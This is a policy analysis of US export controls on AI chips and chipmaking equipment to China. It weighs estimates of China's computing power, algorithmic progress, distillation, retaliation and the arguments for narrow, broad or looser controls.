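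A developer with far less computing power can still lag only a short time behind, because matching an existing model takes less computing power every year as developers find more efficient methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a California institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites an earlier finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. The higher figures depend heavily on including a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computing power for their ability.

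If the requirement falls by a factor of F each year, a developer that follows seven months later needs this share of the original computing power:

**Share needed = 1 ÷ F^(7/12)**

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Share needed after seven months |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 53% |
| 16 times | 20% |
| 60 times | 9% |

A Chinese developer could therefore be seven months behind with either half or a tenth of its American rival's computing power, so the lag alone cannot show how much the chip shortage matters.

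McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served its models mostly on Western hardware in 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies also appear to have developed recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as described earlier. However, *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, finds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they have no choice.

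### How far better algorithms can replace chips

New evidence from the American company Anthropic suggests that training a leading model takes less computing power than outsiders had assumed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published figures on how its base models had improved over time. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), where a commenter points out that the strongest Claude models could still have used more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

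China has enough chips for training runs of that size. At 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a well-run cluster, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A company could finish in 90 days with 32,500 H100s, about 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent agreed to rent through a Japanese provider would be enough, since they are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s.

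If a leading model can be trained with under 10²⁶ operations, a company doesn't need one of the world's largest data centers to make one. That would weaken one argument for the controls, which is that China's shortage of computing power will get worse as models advance. McGuire infers this from the computing power used in the largest training runs, which has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

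But developers need chips for more than the final training run. They also use them to test research ideas, many of which fail, and to run the finished model for customers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish also describes it as an important foundation for research, according to the Chinese news site ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. If so, a company with more chips could run more AI systems to do that work.

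*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a mathematical model to predict how computing power affects the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the model, spending on computing power improves AI systems directly and also helps researchers find better algorithms, so a slowdown in computing power slows progress in both ways. The model assumes that AI cannot keep improving through software alone, the case in which chips would matter least.

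Some improvements are also hard to discover without large experiments. Epoch AI estimates that using the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps as much as having 10 to 50 times as much computing power at large scale. But some improvements of this kind show little benefit or even do harm in small tests, so a company short of chips may miss them. Once someone else publishes such an improvement, the company can use it without repeating the experiments. This is one reason followers need less computing power than leaders.

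### Copying from American models

Chinese developers can also use American models to train their own, a method called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes less computing power than training a model to find good answers on its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) on that scale cannot replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. It could help much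 more in the later stages, where developers use smaller amounts of carefully chosen data to teach a model to reason, write software and use tools.

Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their models' ability came from copying. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and Chinese developers have published original methods that American companies can use. Distillation makes the measured lag a poor test of the chip controls, because it lets a company with few chips benefit from its American rival's chips. It could also keep the lag short even if the gap in computing power kept growing.

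### How much of the gap the controls caused

Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, but some of Nvidia's lead has other causes. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. It has about twice the area of silicon for calculation, and denser transistors, better design and higher power account for the remaining factor of roughly three. The controls are partly responsible for the difference in area too, since Huawei probably chose small dies to suit SMIC. Nvidia's software advantage long predates the controls. AMD can use TSMC's factories and Korean memory freely, yet it sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

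Money is another cause. McGuire finds that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio will reach nine by 2027. He argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get chips. That is probably part of the reason, but they also have less income to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers and so has less money to buy chips.

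One way to estimate the controls' overall effect is to calculate how much computing power China would have bought from Nvidia in 2026 without them. Before the controls, Nvidia got 20% to 25% of its revenue from China. A fifth of its 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies could afford to spend only a seventh as much as American ones, they would get an eighth of the output, or 2.9 million.

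| H100-equivalents added in 2026 | With controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia chips | small | 2.9 to 4.6 million |
| Chinese chips | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.5 million | none |
| Newly rented chips abroad | 0.7 million | none |
| Total | 2.3 million | 4.0 to 5.7 million |

The figure for Chinese chips is based on the assumption that other designers add as much to Huawei's output as they have in the past. The smuggling figure repeats Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the rental figure is ChinaTalk's count for Johor and Batam. On these assumptions, the controls cut the computing power China added in 2026 by 40% to 60%.

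The true effect could be smaller. Beijing has kept out some American chips that Washington was willing to sell, and it might have limited imports anyway to protect Huawei. Chinese companies might also have bought fewer Chinese chips if they could have bought Nvidia's. The effect could also be larger, because without the controls Huawei could have kept using TSMC and bought as much Korean memory as it could afford.

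The same rates of algorithmic progress give a rough estimate of how far Chinese models would lag with half the computing power. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a developer with half as much reaches the same level about eight months later. If it falls 16-fold a year, the delay is about three months, and if it falls 60-fold, about two. These estimates assume that Chinese researchers find or copy better algorithms just as quickly with half the chips. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress also depends on computing power, the delay would be longer and would grow for as long as the shortage lasted.

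## The case for narrow, broad or looser controls

People can disagree about whether export controls were worthwhile and what Washington should restrict next, even if the controls halved the computing power China added in 2026. Some would restrict only the best chips and the machines that make them. Others would also restrict parts, repairs, memory, software and the rental of computing power. Part of the Trump administration has favored selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them. Critics of all these policies think hardware controls are becoming less useful or doing more harm than good.

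### Restricting only the chokepoints

A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Supporters of narrow controls would therefore restrict only what China can neither make nor replace, and chipmaking equipment fits that description best. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby debates the policy with Chris McGuire, who worked on it in the Biden White House. McGuire calls equipment the foundation of the controls, because five companies make most of the advanced machines and nobody can remove American technology from the supply chain.

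Huawei's history supports him. In 2019 it designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, McGuire says in an interview with Schneider, in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huawei still had good designers but had lost access to a leading factory.

In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) also consider equipment perhaps the most genuine chokepoint. They want selective controls that Japan and the Netherlands share, along with steady federal funding for research. They doubt that the United States can keep the best chips from China forever, so they aim for a lead long enough for America to build other advantages. CSIS says the controls' main tasks are to prevent large-scale smuggling and to keep Huawei and SMIC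 from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, but concedes that controls can at best slow China down in both areas.

### Closing the gaps

Supporters of broad controls answer that China will use any channel Washington leaves open. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) calls the export-control bills before the Senate "interlocking and complementary." He argues that finished chips give China computing power now and chipmaking tools let it make advanced chips later, so he would restrict both, along with the parts and servicing that keep the tools running. Besides the three bills now in the defense package, he supports the Remote Access Security Act on rented chips, a bill to keep Chinese machines out of subsidized American factories, and another against copying American models. Patel and colleagues made a similar case for restricting the memory maker CXMT.

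Many members of Congress agree with much of this. In February 2026 a bipartisan group wrote to the Commerce and State Departments that restrictions on particular companies "cannot substitute for countrywide restrictions" on the most important tools. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

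### Selling chips but not tools

Jensen Huang makes the best-known case for selling chips. He argues in *I take full responsibility*, his prepared remarks to lawmakers on December 1, 2026, that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale." Huawei could then develop its own standards and sell its systems abroad, as it did with 5G telephone networks. Huang accepts that national security must limit some sales. He also says the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

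Huang did not discuss chipmaking tools in these remarks, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on them were crucial to America's lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The same administration licensed H200 sales, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the AI Overwatch Act.

Restricting sales of chipmaking tools to China and allowing sales of Nvidia's chips could support each other. Without better tools, Huawei cannot make enough good chips. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to put up with Huawei's and will keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Washington could then threaten to cut off their supply. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer, who gains power over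 customers once they are hooked.

### Relying less on hardware controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware was a good chokepoint in the Cold War, when it almost entirely determined computing power. Developers can now get more from the same chips through better algorithms, and smugglers supply some of the restricted chips. The article adds that putting AI to use across an economy may matter more than building the best model first. It proposes keeping export controls and adding limits on the computing power used for training, checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users may ask the models to do. Supporters of broad controls want similar checks on cloud customers.

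Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, is more skeptical. She argues that controls can slow some Chinese progress but cannot reverse it, and that a clean, enforceable separation of the two chip industries is impossible. Her example is Washington's decision to let TSMC keep shipping American tools to its factories in China. Refusing would have hurt the toolmakers and companies that buy simple chips for cars and vacuum cleaners.

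In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman expects the three chip bills to have an effect similar to that of a defense bill he voted for in 1998. That bill put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules.

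The comparison is weaker for advanced chips than for satellites. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a foreign company can't easily design a chip that American law doesn't cover. Huawei can ignore that law, but it has few chips to export. The warning applies better to buyers in friendly countries, who might choose Chinese chips in a few years if American ones come with too many conditions.

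In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Some Chinese executives play down the controls' effect on China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about them. CSIS reports that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. But Ren had reason to sound confident in front of Xi, and Feith points out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Chinese officials also asked Washington in 2025 to loosen its memory controls, which suggests that those controls mattered.

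### Do chip and tool controls reinforce each other?

Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power. They can make 30 themselves and get the other 70 by importing chips or renting them abroad.

| What Washington restricts | Units China gets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Imports only | 100 |
| Rental only | 100 |
| Imports and rental | 30 |

Neither restriction achieves anything alone, but together they remove 70 units. Controls on two channels reinforce each other when buyers can easily switch from one channel to the other. Chip and tool controls reinforce each other in the same way, except that switching takes years. If Washington restricted only chips, Chinese factories could expand until they filled the gap. If it restricted only tools, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips instead of relying on those factories.

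Real buyers cannot switch this freely, but there is good evidence that they do switch. CSIS cites a report by The Information that Chinese companies had almost no interest in large-scale smuggling while they could legally buy the H800 and the similar A800. After BIS banned both chips in October 2023, smuggling and rental grew into large businesses.

Controls on dies and controls on memory overlap, because an AI chip needs both parts. As long as memory limits China's output of AI chips more than dies do, a ban on new lithography scanners would add little. A government might still want both controls as insurance, because it cannot know whether CXMT will learn to make good memory before SMIC learns to make better dies.

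The evidence therefore favors broad controls where buyers can switch between sources, and narrower ones where two controls limit the same product. The November 2026 rental rule will test this after February 17, 2027, its deadline for existing data centers. If smuggling or rental inside the United States rises as foreign rental falls, the case for closing the remaining gaps will strengthen. If neither rises much, buyers find it harder to switch than in the example, and Washington can leave some gaps open without weakening the controls much.

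### Would selling chips slow Huawei down?

Huang's strategy can work only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy enough American chips that Huawei loses customers, and if that loss slows Huawei's chip development.

Nvidia told investors in an August 2026 filing that the Chinese government had itself restricted sales of some H200 products, The Korea Times reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." He argued that China will build its own chip industry anyway, and that American chips would only give it a boost during the many years this takes. Amodei, like Huang, has a commercial interest in the question, since his company competes with Chinese developers.

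American sales would not take many customers from Huawei at present either. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames the controls for this growth. Competition from Nvidia might force Huawei to cut prices and leave it less money for research. But while memory is in short supply, Huawei would probably still sell nearly all the chips it makes.

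The best evidence for Huang's side comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by Federal Reserve Bank of New York and academic researchers. It found that Chinese companies on American restricted lists replaced lost American suppliers partly with new Chinese ones, so controls do send business to Chinese firms. The study does not show that those firms would lose the business if Washington lifted the controls, and a customer that Washington has cut off once has reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

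Feith argues that loosening the controls would subsidize China's effort to replace American technology. He also thinks Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success, because Chinese companies could use American chips to build cloud services and AI models, then compete with American companies in other countries.

The comparison with 5G has limits too. Schneider points out that Nvidia and TSMC, which have a large part of the world's investment behind them, are much stronger than Huawei's Western rivals in telecommunications were. Huawei also has to meet demand for AI chips at home before it can export many.

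McGuire also argues that selling China chips only slightly better than its own gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are, because they can sell more if officials believe them. He and Schneider cite Huang's 2025 remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Moolenaar's proposal to tie the export limit to China's best chip would create the same incentive.

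For now, the evidence is against the dependence argument. The argument would be stronger if Beijing allowed large purchases of Nvidia's chips and Huawei then had to cut prices or reduce production. It would also be stronger if CXMT ended Huawei's memory shortage.

### What lost sales cost American companies

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so by reducing those sales, controls could weaken the industry they are supposed to protect. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the worst case as a "death spiral," in which lower sales lead to less research, worse products and still lower sales.

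ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, estimates how much research is at stake. American companies sold about $77 billion worth of chips to China in 2024, half of everything China bought. ITIF calculated how much they would lose in four scenarios and assumed that research would remain 17.7% of sales:

**$76.7 billion in lost sales × 17.7% ≈ $13.6 billion less research a year**

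It divided the lost sales among other countries' companies according to their existing market shares.

| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost American sales | Lost research | Chinese companies' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion | $9.1 billion |

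The scenario in the last row, a complete loss of the Chinese market, including chips for phones and cars, would cut American chip companies' research by about a quarter. No current bill would cause such a loss. Chinese companies would pick up only 12% of the lost sales, and companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan would pick up most of the rest. ITIF assumes that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule to block those companies' sales.

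ITIF calls its assumption of a fixed research share conservative, because companies usually cut that share when sales fall. Its assumption that sales blocked in China are lost altogether is more doubtful for AI chips. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, which at ITIF's ratio would pay for about $9 billion of research a year. But Nvidia cannot make enough chips for its customers elsewhere, so most chips it doesn't sell to China go to someone else. The assumption may hold better for chipmaking tools, because China provided 39% of the five largest toolmakers' revenue in 2024 and the companies may not find other buyers as quickly.

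Crosignani and colleagues measured what happened to American companies after earlier controls. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutions that BIS had put on its restricted lists, then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied them. They compared those suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry over the same period.

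Suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than expected when BIS restricted a customer. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value and a total of $130 billion, which implies about 150 affected suppliers. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks tightened their lending. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not gain replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries.

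But the firms did not significantly cut capital spending. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls had not changed the firms' long-term opportunities much, and CSIS treats it as evidence against a death spiral. Capital spending pays for things like buildings and machines, so it is only indirect evidence about research. The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, so it is not directly comparable with ITIF's annual sales figures.

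The study covers many kinds of technology, and its data end around the time of the first broad chip controls. Most of the data predate the AI boom, which has made it easy to find replacement customers for AI chips. The study still offers a useful argument for narrow controls. American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers as well as listed ones, probably because they feared that the unlisted customers would pass goods on. Adding a company to the Entity List can therefore make American exporters lose more sales than the law requires.

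Lost revenue has probably led some American companies to cut research, but there is little sign that it has weakened Nvidia's research. That could change when the memory shortage ends, which Epoch AI expects no earlier than 2028. If Nvidia then had chips it could not sell elsewhere, each blocked sale to China would reduce its revenue, and ITIF's calculation would become more realistic. A fall in toolmakers' research spending after the MATCH Act took effect would be an earlier sign that controls were reducing American research.

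### What makes China retaliate

The record so far does not show the risk of retaliation rising steadily with each new control. If it did, and if new controls did little more to restrain China, Washington would do better to stop at a few.

| American control | What China did next | Computing power affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools, October 2022 | Banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023; required licenses for gallium and germanium | Large, after BIS closed early gaps |
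| Memory and more tools, December 2024 | Banned several mineral exports to the United States the next day | Large; memory became Huawei's main limit |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Announced sweeping rare-earth controls ten days later | No estimate; the rule covered thousands of companies in many industries |
| Chip rental, November 2026 | Issued a warning, then extended its suspension of the mineral ban | About 1 million H100-equivalents in use, with 1.8 million more forecast for 2027 |

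China reacted most strongly to the Affiliates Rule, which was the control least specific to AI. It reacted least to the limits on renting computing power, although these could remove more of it than Huawei makes in a year.

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and trade disputes complicate all the recent ones. China's Unreliable Entity List lets Beijing restrict a foreign company's trade and investment in China. Mariani reports in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that China added 76 foreign organizations to the list in 2025, compared with three in 2024 and two in 2023. In 2025 Washington imposed sweeping tariffs but, after January, no lasting new controls on AI chips or tools, so much of the retaliation was probably about tariffs. China can also retaliate without announcing anything. Mariani reports that American companies were still complaining of slow rare-earth licenses after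 the May 2026 summit, although American officials said Beijing was complying with the truce.

Soon after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Schneider and McGuire discussed how the United States had "escalation dominance" in a trade war, meaning that it could always escalate further than China. BIS suspended the rule within weeks. Washington may well have had stronger measures available, but it was unwilling to accept the consequences of using them.

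BIS can suspend an export control in return for minerals, which gives Beijing a reason to threaten a shortage. If the controls were written into law, a president could not trade them away as easily, so China would gain less from such a threat. But if Beijing retaliated anyway, the dispute would be harder to end.

The MATCH Act carries more risk than the rental rule because its ban on scanners would also hold back Chinese production of ordinary chips. Japan, which would have to enforce part of it, already fears a shortage of yttrium. The evidence so far suggests that controls aimed closely at AI add more restraint than risk, and that rules covering whole networks of companies add more risk than restraint. But if Beijing revives its rare-earth rules when its suspensions expire on January 10 and 27, 2027, and cites the new chip laws, then AI controls carry more risk than the rental case suggests.

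### Does it matter how soon powerful AI arrives?

Blocking a shipment of chips reduces China's computing power within months, while blocking chipmaking tools takes years to have the same effect. The best mix of controls therefore depends partly on when AI becomes powerful enough to shift the military or economic balance.

The estimates of what China would gain if Washington lifted each control allow a crude comparison. For tools, the table assumes that better machines would quadruple Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents from the start of 2030, and that Huawei would have enough memory. Two years of extra production would then add:

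**3 × 880,000 × 2 ≈ 5.3 million H100-equivalents**

| Control | Kept from China by the end of 2027 | Kept from China by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the H200s and similar chips already approved | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| Limiting rental | 1.8 million | At least 1.8 million |
| Restricting tools | Little | About 5.3 million |

Limits on chips and rental would have nearly all the effect if the critical period comes before 2028, but limits on chipmaking tools would matter most if it comes in the 2030s. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, or until about mid-2028 if the president signs the bill this month. New limits on tool sales would have had little time to work by then.

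Limits on servicing could take effect faster than other tool controls, because machines without expert maintenance could start to ruin more chips within about a year. Eastland reports that Congress has softened the MATCH Act, which would now require companies like ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning them from doing so outright. How soon the act affects Chinese production may depend on how often officials grant permission.

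Short forecasts also weaken the case for selling chips now and stopping later. McGuire warns that a stop would take a few years to have its full effect, because China would keep the chips it had already bought. The benefits Huang expects, such as developers staying with CUDA, would take years to build up, while Chinese companies could use the chips at once. But retaliation can also be quick, as the yttrium shortage showed.

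Mallaby doubts that a short lead is worth much. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, he argues, the country that adopts AI faster may gain more than the one with the better model. McGuire replies that China would be ahead overall if it had equally good models and also adopted them faster. He thinks faster adoption could not make up for a US lead of 18 to 24 months, and that the controls will have more effect as leading models need more chips.

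Much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If models change little in six months, a company can wait for a Chinese version and lose almost nothing. But if they improve enough in that time to find and exploit software flaws that nobody could find before, the leading country could protect its own systems first. Faster progress makes each month of delay more valuable, which strengthens the case for controls on chips and rental. Cheaper ways to match the best models would shorten the delay those controls cause. The gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. Chatham House's doubts about hardware controls will look stronger if the model gap stays there while the gap in computing power keeps growing, and McGuire's prediction will look stronger if the model gap lengthens toward 18 months.
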